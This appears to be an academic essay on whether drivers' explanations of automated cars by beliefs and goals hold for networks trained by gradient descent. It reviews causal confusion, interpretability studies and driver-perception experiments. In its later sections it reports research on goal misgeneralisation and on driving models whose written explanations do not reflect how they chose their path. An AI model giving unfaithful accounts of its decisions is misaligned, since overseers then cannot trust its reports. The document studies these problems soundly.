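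Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2014 study in which Waytz and colleagues found that ascribing mental states to an automated vehicle affected people's willingness to trust it. The researchers had given one version of the car a name and a human voice, so some of the trust may have come from the voice.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found in *When robots appear to have a mind* that people attribute more agency, and somewhat more responsibility, to a robot when it seems to fail for lack of effort than when it seems to lack the ability. "It couldn't see" describes a lack of ability, while "nope, your turn" sounds more like a lack of effort. If the result carries over to cars, an owner who takes the second description seriously would probably blame the car more, and perhaps the manufacturer less.

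A driver who literally believes that the car panicked should also be less ready to give up that explanation than one who is using shorthand or pretending, because they would need a reason to stop believing it. The Delft interviewee who spoke of the car panicking took most of it back at once, which fits shorthand or pretence better than literal belief.

### What to ask drivers

There is little direct evidence from drivers. Neither Perry and Ammari nor the Delft researchers report asking owners whether they meant their words for mental states literally. Ladak and colleagues asked Americans to rate a Tesla's moral agency, which is a different question, and did not select them as drivers.

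A pilot study of people's views on robot minds offers a model for studying drivers' beliefs about cars. Thellman, Datteri and Ziemke (2026) gave 66 people a questionnaire that distinguished realist, anti-realist and agnostic views. They asked separately about today's robots and about robots in principle, then had participants reflect and answer again to see how firm their views were.

A study of drivers should begin with a manoeuvre that has just surprised the owner, and ask for an explanation and a prediction before anyone mentions minds. It should then ask about seeing, believing, wanting and feeling one at a time, and put the same questions about a human driver and a satnav. Last, the researchers could tell owners that engineers had checked the software and found nothing in it that stood for a wall. The four readings suggest different responses:

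| What the owner meant | "Did it really think that?" | After hearing from the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | Yes | Gives up the explanation or proposes another belief |
| Shorthand | Not as a person would, but it registered something | Asks for a better description, or keeps the old one if it still predicts the braking |
| Pretence | Of course not | Keeps the line as a joke |
| Habit of speech | Has no ready answer | Sees nothing to correct |

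Some owners will form an opinion only because a researcher asks for one. Asking again a few weeks later would help identify them, since an answer made up on the spot is more likely to change.

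## Which assumptions fail when the car learned to drive by gradient descent?

When engineers tell an owner that they found nothing in the car's software that stood for a wall, what they were looking for depends on how the owner's explanation was supposed to work. Each account of mind-reading requires something different of whatever it explains. A carry-over condition is a requirement that a machine must meet for a way of explaining people to work on it too. Drivers can explain a car however they like, whatever is inside it, but these conditions determine whether their explanations are true, or at least useful for predicting what the car will do next.

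### Whose reasons explain the hesitation?

The New Jersey owner who blamed his car's hesitation on the engineers' precautions was taking the design stance and looking for their reasons. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that Dennett's design stance is two stances. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that a rational designer gave the thing its purpose and its parts their functions. In the teleological design stance, the predictor assumes only that the parts have functions and perform them.

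Dennett's examples differ on whether the maker's intentions matter. Someone who buys an old flat iron to use as a doorstop can ignore what its maker intended. But he also described reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues keep both versions because people use both to describe artefacts.

Explaining a car's behaviour through its designer works only if somebody's reasons lie behind that behaviour. If a car with a hand-written planner waits for seven-second gaps in traffic, an engineer chose that number and can say why. Nobody chose such a number for a car that learned to drive. Its hesitation might come from training on recordings of hesitant drivers, or from a simulator score that heavily penalised near misses. In the second case, the engineers' caution still helps to explain the hesitation, because it led them to choose the penalty that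 produced it.

Engineers' reasons also explain what they build around the network. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a driving-simulation contest. In early trials, most of the at-fault collisions happened when the learned driver's plan did not start to brake for slower or stationary vehicles ahead. The team therefore added a separate module that detects obstacles and brakes for them. If that module stopped a real car, a passenger could correctly explain the stop by the team's reason for adding it.

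The version without a designer requires only that the parts have functions, as a heart does, not that anyone intended those functions. Finding out whether a driving network has such parts requires research on its internal workings.

Malfunction is harder to make sense of in a neural network. Vermaas and colleagues report the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that an artefact malfunctions only relative to what its designers or users intended. By that standard, a car that brakes hard for a shadow is malfunctioning, because neither its maker nor its owner wants it to. But nobody intended any particular weight in the network to do anything, so an engineer who looks for the broken part may find that every weight still has the value training gave it.

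### Can training be the designer?

A defender of the design stance can reply that training designed the network. Dennett argued similarly about living things, crediting their design to natural selection, or "Mother Nature". People can sensibly ask what the parts of the eye are for, even though nobody planned it. Likewise, the weights in a driving network have their values because those values lowered the error in training.

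*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) examines a well-known objection to this view of natural selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates. On his account, mutation and inheritance explain why a cat has sharp teeth, and selection explains only why its blunt-toothed rivals are gone. Other philosophers dispute this, and Nanay does not settle the matter.

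Sober's objection is weak when applied to gradient descent, because training corrects a single network's weights rather than keeping good networks and discarding bad ones. Past errors therefore explain fairly directly why this network has the weights it has.

The comparison with natural selection is weaker when it comes to consequences. Selection depended on what happened to an animal's ancestors, whereas imitation learning only compares the network's action with a recording. An action that would have caused a crash counts as an error of a certain size, but no crash happens. Reinforcement learning does use the consequences of actions, though they are usually simulated.

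Reverse engineering is also less reliable on a trained network. Engineers who use it ask what a part would be good for, but training keeps anything that lowers the error, including coincidences in the recordings. A part may be there because it helped predict what the human driver did, which isn't a reason to brake. Training can therefore give parts functions without a designer, but it can't supply the sensible reasons the New Jersey owner was looking for.

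### Why low error is good evidence only in familiar traffic

The intentional stance doesn't require a designer. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a player can take it towards a chess computer regardless of the computer's origin. But the system must behave in a way that is close to the best for whatever goal the predictor ascribes to it. Natural selection gave Dennett grounds to expect this of living things, though he claimed it only for "at least some of the more common event-types" that they meet.

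If the average training error is low, the car does roughly what human drivers did in the recorded situations, and human drivers mostly do sensible things for people who want to arrive unhurt. An owner who works out the sensible move will therefore usually predict the car correctly, but this reasoning only covers traffic like that in the recordings.

Low error shows much less about how a network will drive in situations unlike the recorded ones, because the error is measured only on recorded moments. If no recording includes an overturned lorry, one network could brake for it while another with the same low error drives into it.

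Dangerous situations are also scarce in recordings because people avoid them. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, point out that human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed. A car trained on these recordings may end up in that position after a small mistake, having seen few examples of it.

Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop tests, which compare the network's plans with recordings, from closed-loop tests, in which its actions affect what it encounters next. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that systems with good open-loop results often drive much worse in closed loop. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner that scored highly in open loop by following the centre line of a lane while largely ignoring other road users. Anyone who treated that planner as a rational driver would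 predict its behaviour well only while its path was clear.

### The light on the dashboard

A network can also match the recorded driving for a reason that fails on the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn from the same human driver. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

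Training would favour the light because the rule "brake if the light is on" is rarely wrong. Suppose a recording contains ten moments per second, and in 1,000 of them the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because of a pedestrian. The light shows whether the brake was on a moment earlier, so the rule is wrong only twice, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops.

The rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the way" is wrong more often than the rule based on the light, because people react late. If the driver brakes half a second after the pedestrian steps out and releases the brake half a second after she has gone, the pedestrian rule is wrong at ten moments. If braking counts as 1 and not braking as 0, the average squared error is 0.002 for the light rule and 0.010 for the pedestrian rule. Gradient descent therefore lowers the error more by relying on the light than by relying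 on the pedestrian.

On the road, the network controls the brake. The light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on, so the car keeps driving towards the pedestrian.

The dashboard example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, for example, they printed the player's previous move on the screen. The network given this information predicted the expert's moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

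They also reprint results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | Error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information matched human drivers better in offline tests but drove worse. The collision figures have wide margins of error, but this network did worse on all three measures of driving.

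An owner watching a car head for a pedestrian would naturally say that it hadn't seen her, which implies that a clearer view would help. That is wrong for the network that relies on the light, because the pedestrian could be in plain sight without changing what the car does.

Recordings alone are often not enough to detect such a mistake, because the light and the braking always occur together in them, so someone has to intervene. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the best subset either by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act and scoring the results.

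*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and describes two common forms. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. The paper mentions that some researchers instead blame the shift from recorded situations to new ones, but the result for an owner is much the same either way.

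Reinforcement learning in closed loop, where the network's actions affect what happens next, can help. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated test in which an end-to-end network braked only once a merging vehicle was close to its lane, and hit it. A network given this further training had a substantially lower collision rate across the test scenes. The training makes near-optimal behaviour more likely in situations the simulator includes, but can't guarantee it in others.

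### A competent car with the wrong goal

Causal confusion makes a car drive badly, but training can also produce skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network often ran skilfully past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other.

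A driving network could learn to go when the car ahead goes, instead of when the light is green. Both rules produce the same behavior when the driver ahead obeys the light. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found a hint of this in a network that scores possible paths separately on progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. A feature that responds to a close vehicle ahead also affected the traffic-light score. They attribute this to the training data, in which a close vehicle ahead often means a junction.

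It did no visible harm in their tests, where the network scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. They don't report testing the network behind a car that runs a red light, where the difference would show.

The intentional stance works better for a car that has learned the wrong goal than for one that is causally confused. An owner who realised that the car was following the vehicle ahead could predict its behaviour by ascribing that goal to it. But under Dennett's method, the owner works out what the car ought to want from what it is for, and cars aren't built to follow other vehicles through red lights. The owner would have to learn the real goal from the car's behaviour, probably in a dangerous situation.

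### When the light matters more than the pedestrian

Networks react to some patterns that people can't see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly, so that a dog, for example, still looked like a dog to people but contained faint patterns that a network associated with cats. They labelled the picture "cat" and trained a new network on pictures altered and labelled in this way. Nearly all the training labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns were therefore real evidence of what ordinary photographs show.

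No one has shown that such patterns cause phantom braking. If they did, a driver who looked for the cause would see only a clear road. The driver couldn't work out what the car ought to believe, because that requires starting from what the driver knows is visible.

Networks may also react to things that people can see but wouldn't treat as a reason. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving networks on 246 scenes from Singapore, each with a pedestrian near the car's path. They erased the pedestrian from one copy of each scene, darkened another copy to look like night, and measured how far each change moved the network's planned path. A separate detection program still found the pedestrian in about 90% of the darkened pictures.

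A network that plans like a sensible driver should react more to the pedestrian than to the lighting. This happened in only 4% to 23% of the scenes, depending on the network. Most of the recorded cars were stationary, so they often didn't need to react to the pedestrian. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the networks given input that the car was moving. This produced 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where she would be. In 15 of these cases (1.9%), adding her to the scene made the network plan a path that clearly avoided her.

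These results seem to count against the assumption of near-optimal behaviour, but the test was harsh. Yang and colleagues compared single plans covering two and a half seconds, so the networks had no chance to react as the pedestrian came closer. One of the six networks had learned to drive entirely in a simulator. A careful person might also slow down at night, so the lighting isn't completely irrelevant. All six are research models, which may drive worse than the networks in cars people own.

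### Are there beliefs in the network?

Theory-theory describes what goes on in the driver, so drivers could apply a theory of mind to a car with nothing like a mind in it. But "it thought the shadow was a wall" is literally true only if something in the car fits the theory. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the best-known account of what that would be. They argue that folk psychology assumes propositional modularity, which means that beliefs are separate from one another, have meanings, and cause behaviour.

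They illustrate it with Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office: to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. According to folk psychology, it is possible that only one of these reasons made her go. Similarly, when a car stops behind another vehicle at a red light, its owner can ask whether it stopped for the light or for the vehicle, and assumes there is an answer.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network in which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true, which was not among the 16. No part of the network stored any one sentence, because many of the weights contributed to every answer. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have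 eggs", the weights differed throughout the network, and nobody could point to the ones that held the added belief.

They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs. Whether human memory does work like this is controversial, but engineers do build cars that use neural networks. It is still an open question whether a driving network spreads its information as thoroughly as the toy network did.

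Critics replied that the toy network might store its sentences separately in some way nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a way would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to find it.

Another reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes a sentence. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last, whereas the pattern disappears with the next input. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today. The objection is good for long-standing beliefs, but it hardly affects the beliefs that drivers most often ascribe to cars, because a perceptual belief that something is in the lane ought to disappear once the car has passed it.

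Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects the inference itself, arguing that a state can be spread across a whole network and still cause things. Similarly, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia plays a distinct role in heredity, although the chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. In her view, folk psychology assumes that beliefs cause behaviour, but not that a brain or a machine has to store them in a particular way.

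Egan's argument is convincing, and it makes the condition easier for a car to meet because researchers don't have to find a separate part that holds the belief. But the belief must still have effects, so a change in what the network registers about an obstacle should change the car's braking.

### What researchers find inside driving networks

Several teams have recently looked for such states, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, or features:

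x ≈ D · z

Here *x* is the activity at one moment, *D* is a dictionary of features, and *z* gives the amount of each feature, which is zero for most features. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers then look at the scenes in which it is strongest.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this to a small driving network with one camera. Groups of features matched the route (straight on, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without route labels. When the team edited only the traffic light, from green to red, certain features changed and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. This looks quite like a perceptual belief with the right effect on the planned path.

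The link between features and braking was weak, though. The team amplified individual features that had responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and checked whether the car braked as expected. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation was 0.17.

Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a vehicle ahead, with differing sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. One responded only on certain road layouts. An owner who says the car "knows there is a car in front" may be describing a dozen overlapping states as if they were one.

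They also showed that features can strongly affect driving. Removing three of them raised the network's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593 and made it drive more cautiously. However, they had picked these three for their effect on the scores, not for what the features represented. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so it doesn't capture the network's activity perfectly.

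Cercola and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a driving network acts on what it registers. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, in pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple program could almost always tell from the network's internal activity whether the obstacle was there, yet 58% of the paths the network planned ran into it. At distances of 8 to 12 metres, every scene produced such paths.

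The network based its planned speed mostly on the car's past speed. Removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned speed roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. For steering, the cameras mattered much more.

In a second test, the researchers made a vehicle ahead stop in 24 reconstructed scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed a little, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. The researchers then gave the model's path generator the vehicle's position and pushed the planned paths away from it, without changing any weights. The collisions stopped, so the model had already been able to plan a safe stop.

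Each of those 13 cars saw the vehicle in the sense that matters to an engineer, although an owner inside would have said it didn't. The car's internal state varied with the obstacle, as a belief should, but had far too little effect on the brakes. Lewis's definition requires a belief to have the usual effects as well as the usual causes, so this state meets at best half of it. It also fails Egan's easier condition.

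Other networks may do better. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a model that slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had camera images and drove on when it had none. This is a single scene, but it shows that a network that registers an obstacle doesn't always fail to brake for it.

None of these teams examined the networks in Tesla's or Waymo's cars. Waymo's engineers make their network produce an explicit description of the scene, and they could check a driver's explanation against it. But the Nvidia model shows that they would also have to check that the description affects what the car does.

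### Would a person have done the same?

Simulation works for an automated car only if the car takes in roughly what a person in its place would take in, and then does roughly what that person would do. The mechanism that produces this behavior can be quite different from a person's.

Training on human driving makes the second kind of likeness probable in ordinary traffic. Two of the networks that Yang and colleagues tested produced plans that covered 1.01 and 1.13 times the distance the human driver had travelled in the same scenes. An owner who imagined driving there would have predicted those distances quite well.

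The likeness disappeared when a pedestrian was in danger. Yang and colleagues scored how much seeing the pedestrian improved the safety of a plan, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same two networks scored 0.02 and 0.01, while the human drivers scored 0.57. The comparison is imperfect because the pedestrian couldn't be removed from a drive the human had already completed. Owners could come to trust the likeness on uneventful roads and then rely on it in dangerous situations, where it fails.

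Reinforcement learning could weaken the car's resemblance to human drivers, since it rewards outcomes and not human habits. But it could also strengthen the resemblance if, for example, a network learns in a simulator to brake earlier for merging traffic and so drives more like a careful person.

The car's sensory input is a bigger problem for simulation. No one can imagine what it is like to perceive with lidar, and even cameras can mislead an owner. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's images from one network's input did not change its internal features. Someone who imagined having eyes all round would expect that car to notice a lorry coming up behind.

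The car's own past speed is another input that has no close human equivalent. People know how fast they are going, but they don't normally stay put because they have been standing still. A learned driver may do so, which is known as the inertia problem. If it waits too long after a light turns green, its owner will look for something that would make a person wait, such as timidity or a pedestrian, and may not think of the car's past speed.

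Heal restricted simulation to steps that make rational sense, which excludes the collisions in Cercola and colleagues' tests. Owners who imagine a sensible driver cannot get from "there is a stopped vehicle ahead" to "carry on". They can only imagine not seeing the vehicle, as a distracted person might not, and that gives the wrong explanation.

### What hand-written systems share

Some of these failures predate end-to-end driving. Hand-written rules fail in situations the programmers didn't foresee, so a modular car also behaves near-optimally only in familiar traffic. A rule used as a proxy for a goal can also fail to serve that goal, as when a planner that must keep clear of every object in its lane waits behind a plastic bag. But an engineer can at least read the rule and see what happened.

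Most modular cars use neural networks for perception, and these may respond to patterns that people can't see by adding a false obstacle to the planner's list. The planner then brakes, which is the right response to a listed obstacle, and "it thought there was something there" fairly describes the log. Lidar also differs from an eye just as much when hand-written rules process its readings.

Training a car to imitate human drivers can lead to causal confusion, in which an effect of braking is treated as its cause. The car may learn to apply the brakes when the brake light is on, which is a rule nobody would write by hand.

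The table applies each condition to both kinds of car. "Learned driver" means only the network, not any modules engineers added around it.

| Account | What must hold of the car | Learned driver | Hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design stance, with a designer | Someone's reasons lie behind the behaviour | Fails | Holds |
| Design stance, functions only | Its parts have functions and perform them | Unknown | Holds |
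| Intentional stance | It does nearly the best thing for the goal ascribed | Holds in familiar traffic | Holds in familiar traffic |
| Theory-theory, read realistically | It has separate, meaningful states that cause its behaviour | Unknown | Holds |
| Simulation: what it takes in | It registers what a person in its place would | Fails | Fails |
| Simulation: what it does | It acts as a person would on that information | Holds in familiar traffic | Holds in familiar traffic |

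## Do explanations by beliefs and goals help the driver?

An explanation that isn't strictly true of the car can still help its driver if it leads the driver to expect the right thing soon enough to act. Drivers often have very little time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a stopped lorry. To brake comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 32 metres away. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres. If the driver waits to see whether the car will brake, that leaves about a third of a second to notice that it hasn't. A driver who already expects the car to fail to detect the lorry can step in much earlier.

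### Knowing what the car perceives

To predict what a machine will do from its beliefs, a person has to know what it perceives. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that this is unusually hard with robots, because most people who interact with them don't understand their perceptual systems well. A driver, for instance, can't reliably tell by looking at the road what a car with radar has detected.

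In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested the problem on 155 people, using a version of the puppet experiment with the moved chocolate. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets. Someone put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other. When asked where the ball was, the robot pointed. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot moved, as a sign of where they expected it to point.

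When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm in advance chose the one next to the old basket. They evidently assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 still chose that arm, which is close to chance. A person would have seen the ball move, so these viewers didn't simply treat the robot as a person. They seem not to have known what to expect, although only a very strong tendency would show up among ten people.

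In another experiment the baskets made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball was. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people who looked in advance expected the robot to work it out too, and conclude that people's human-centred assumptions are strong. But the arm named in their results would mean the opposite. This is probably a slip, and anyone could check it against the public data.

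The viewers from the first experiment then discovered that the robot was unlike a person. It pointed to the right basket after the opaque curtain and to the wrong one after the transparent curtain. Over five rounds, the share of correct looks went from 26% to 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%, so most of the improvement came after viewers had been surprised once. Each group saw only one kind of curtain, so viewers may have learned what the robot could see, or only that it always pointed to the right basket or always to the wrong one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference would matter to a driver on an unfamiliar road, where a rule learned elsewhere may not apply.

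Telling people what the robot could perceive had an uncertain effect. Those who read a description beforehand looked at the correct arm 24 times out of 38 (63%), compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = .11). Thellman and Ziemke suggest that such descriptions may have limited value, but the numbers are too small to conclude much, and the description did help in the opaque-curtain round. On a typical trial, only 38% of participants looked at either arm in advance, so these results describe a minority of the viewers.

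### A version for cars

Researchers could film similar scenes from the driver's seat. In some clips, fog would hide a stopped vehicle from the viewer but not from the car's radar. In others, the viewer would see the vehicle clearly, but slush would cover the radar and low sun would dazzle the cameras. Each clip would freeze just before the car had to brake, and viewers would predict whether it would. The clip would then continue and show them what the car did.

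Five rounds would show how fast people learn. A sixth, with a different obstacle in different weather, would distinguish viewers who had learned what the car can detect from those who had learned a rule that fit the earlier clips. Some clips should show an empty road, because otherwise a viewer who always expects the car to brake would seem well informed.

The experiment should also include clips of a car that detects the vehicle but hits it anyway, as the Nvidia model did in Cercola and colleagues' tests. A viewer who correctly judged what the sensors detected would still get these clips wrong.

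### Deciding when to take over

Owners use their ideas about what the car sees to decide when to drive themselves. The man who avoided Autopilot along a crowded boardwalk chose the place in advance, which gave him far more than a third of a second. The man whose Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill told Perry and Ammari that in Montana, where snowploughs had torn out sections of road, the car "goes right through that". A driver who knows this can take the wheel before the next damaged stretch, whether or not the car fails because it can't see the damage.

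The same man joked that on the highway you can "sing and dance and eat dinner" as long as you hold the wheel and watch the road. But he also described being "a 100th of a second away from grabbing it all the time", and found it exhausting. Drivers who don't know what triggers phantom braking can't tell where to be careful, so they have little choice but to stay ready all the time.

A driver who wrongly thinks that the car has detected something may wait too long to take over, which is more dangerous than taking over unnecessarily because he thinks the car has missed it. If the Virginian is wrong that his car can detect pedestrians hidden from him, or if the car detects them but doesn't brake, his theory makes him less careful where he can't check for himself.

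A driver can also apply a theory too broadly. The Washington State owner thought that her Tesla handed back control only when it lacked the right input. If it "turned off" in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway, as the Tennessee owner's system did, she might be less prepared than someone with no theory.

Perry and Ammari found in interviews that owners act on theories of what the car sees. But they didn't record how often the owners' expectations came true, and their interviews don't show that these owners take over at better moments than owners without such theories.

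### Trust and the feeling of being understood

Researchers have more often measured whether people trust a car than whether explanations by beliefs and goals help the driver. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) used a driving simulator to compare an ordinary car, an automated car, and an automated car with a name and a voice. People trusted the car with a name and a voice most to drive competently. At the time, hardly anyone had used an automated car on the road, and winning people's trust looked like the main obstacle to adoption.

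Extra trust helps a supervising driver only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Giving a car a name doesn't improve its steering or help the driver predict what it will do next. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) cites a 2025 review by Ban and Jeon as evidence that human-like assistants in cars make drivers rely too heavily on the automated driving.

Researchers at Delft have asked whether the car does what the driver has reason to want, which is closer to what the driver needs to know. They take the idea from work on meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for them. One of its conditions, called tracking, is that a system's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people concerned. For example, if a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car tracks this reason if it changes lanes in a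 way the driver finds smooth.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 transcripts from the interviews with Tesla users for remarks about safety or trust near words such as "brake". They judged whether the car had followed the driver's reasons in each case. It had not done so in any of the 37 cases where drivers felt unsafe, but it had also failed to do so in 13 of the 54 cases where drivers felt safe.

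Some of these 13 cases are more reassuring than others. One driver, who said "I keep my foot almost always on the gas pedal", felt safe despite sudden braking because they could override the car at once. Another admired the car for choosing lanes that turned out to be faster ten seconds later. This driver credited the car with knowing better, which could discourage a driver from intervening.

The researchers judged both things from the same remarks, so the overall pattern is less informative than it looks. Someone describing a frightening lane change will naturally say that the car didn't do what they wanted. A later analysis of the interviews, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025), traces failures of tracking to the technology's limits, bad weather, poor roads, and differences between the system's performance and its users' satisfaction.

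George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured behaviour separately from opinion. They had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator while an automated system helped to steer. In half of the automated drives, the person and the system steered together throughout, and in the other half the system released the wheel whenever the person pushed hard enough. During every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the person had to prevent the crash.

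Afterwards, participants rated whether the car had understood their intentions. The less their steering had conflicted with the system's, the more understood they felt (*p* = .001). But the system followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and never adapted to the driver, so it had not understood anyone's intentions. George and colleagues infer that designers might create a feeling of mutual understanding just by tuning the steering. They present the results as preliminary, since the participants were all young people from one university and the data supported only this one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings.

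The experiment also suggests that drivers can be helped without explaining the car by beliefs or goals. Some participants said that gentle forces on the wheel let them feel what the car was about to do. Participants reacted to the swerve sooner when they shared the steering with the car than when control passed back and forth, though this may be because they were already steering.

### Explanations that the car supplies

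If drivers often guess wrongly about the car, it could explain its actions to them. Thellman and de Graaf propose that robots should explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people already explain one another's actions this way. People also tend to rate such explanations highly. Gyevnar and colleagues found this for explanations that seemed to give the car a purpose.

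In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck had 468 people rate a household robot's explanations of 28 actions. After preparing a meal, for example, the robot might give a belief ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), a goal, both, or just a restatement of what it had done. People found explanations that gave both a belief and a goal most useful.

The explanations in that study were correct by design, because the researchers took them from a tree they had drawn up of the robot's goals and the beliefs that would lead it to each action. Nobody has such a tree for a driving system that learned from data. People could rate the explanation "I stopped to let the pedestrian cross" equally highly whether the network had responded to the pedestrian or to something that merely accompanied braking in its training data, as happens in causal confusion.

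Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the decision, a definition that *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) applies to driving. An explanation can be satisfying, or useful to the network, without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a network may drive better when it writes out its reasoning, even if the text doesn't describe how it chose its path.

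A driver with a third of a second to act can't read a sentence, so supplied explanations are more likely to help before a difficult stretch of road, or afterwards, when the driver is deciding what to expect next time.

### A commentator in the passenger seat

How far a driver can rely on a supplied explanation depends on where it comes from. Some systems, such as LINGO-1 from the British company Wayve, only watch the car and comment on it. Hardin compares such a system to a passenger remarking on the driving. The passenger may well be right about why the driver braked, but has to infer the reason from watching.

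Hardin worries about assistants that comment in this way while appearing to be the driver. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already put animated characters in their cars, mostly to run entertainment and similar functions. Hardin expects these characters to start talking about the driving too. If one answers "Why did we stop?" with "I saw a cyclist", the "I" implies access to the driving system that the assistant may not have.

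An assistant could have more access than that, either by receiving some information from inside the driving system, such as which parts of the image most influenced the network, or by being part of the driving model itself. Hardin thinks making it part of the model is the most likely way to get accurate explanations, but sees a danger if passengers can influence the driving by talking. For example, the car might drive more aggressively after a passenger complains that it is too cautious.

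Giving the driving system and the entertainment system separate voices may not solve the problem. Hardin describes a study that tried this and found no significant difference in trust. Hardin proposes telling some passengers during the drive how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system, then measuring how their trust and sense of risk change. This position paper reports no experiment, so it is still a conjecture that passengers would feel betrayed on learning that the assistant wasn't driving.

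### When the model gives its reasons first

A vision-language-action model is a single system that takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and plans a path. Many of these models write the text first, as if thinking before acting. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual information, without the path explicitly depending on the text.

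Where the path can depend on the text, researchers can test whether it does by changing the words and keeping the images the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulator in *VLADriveBench*. They took a text that one model, ORION, had written before braking and inserted it at every moment of another drive. The text clearly affected ORION's plans, but not through its meaning. With the text inserted, ORION planned to travel 0.44 metres less on average over the next three seconds. The reduction was 0.43 metres when the words were shuffled into nonsense, and 0.85 metres when the text was just the word "depicts" repeated.

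Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, responded more sensibly. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian reduced the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a text about accelerating increased it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers let the car drive with a text about a stopped car, after six seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would normally have been. The simulator's images didn't look like the real roads the model was trained on, so it may have relied on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

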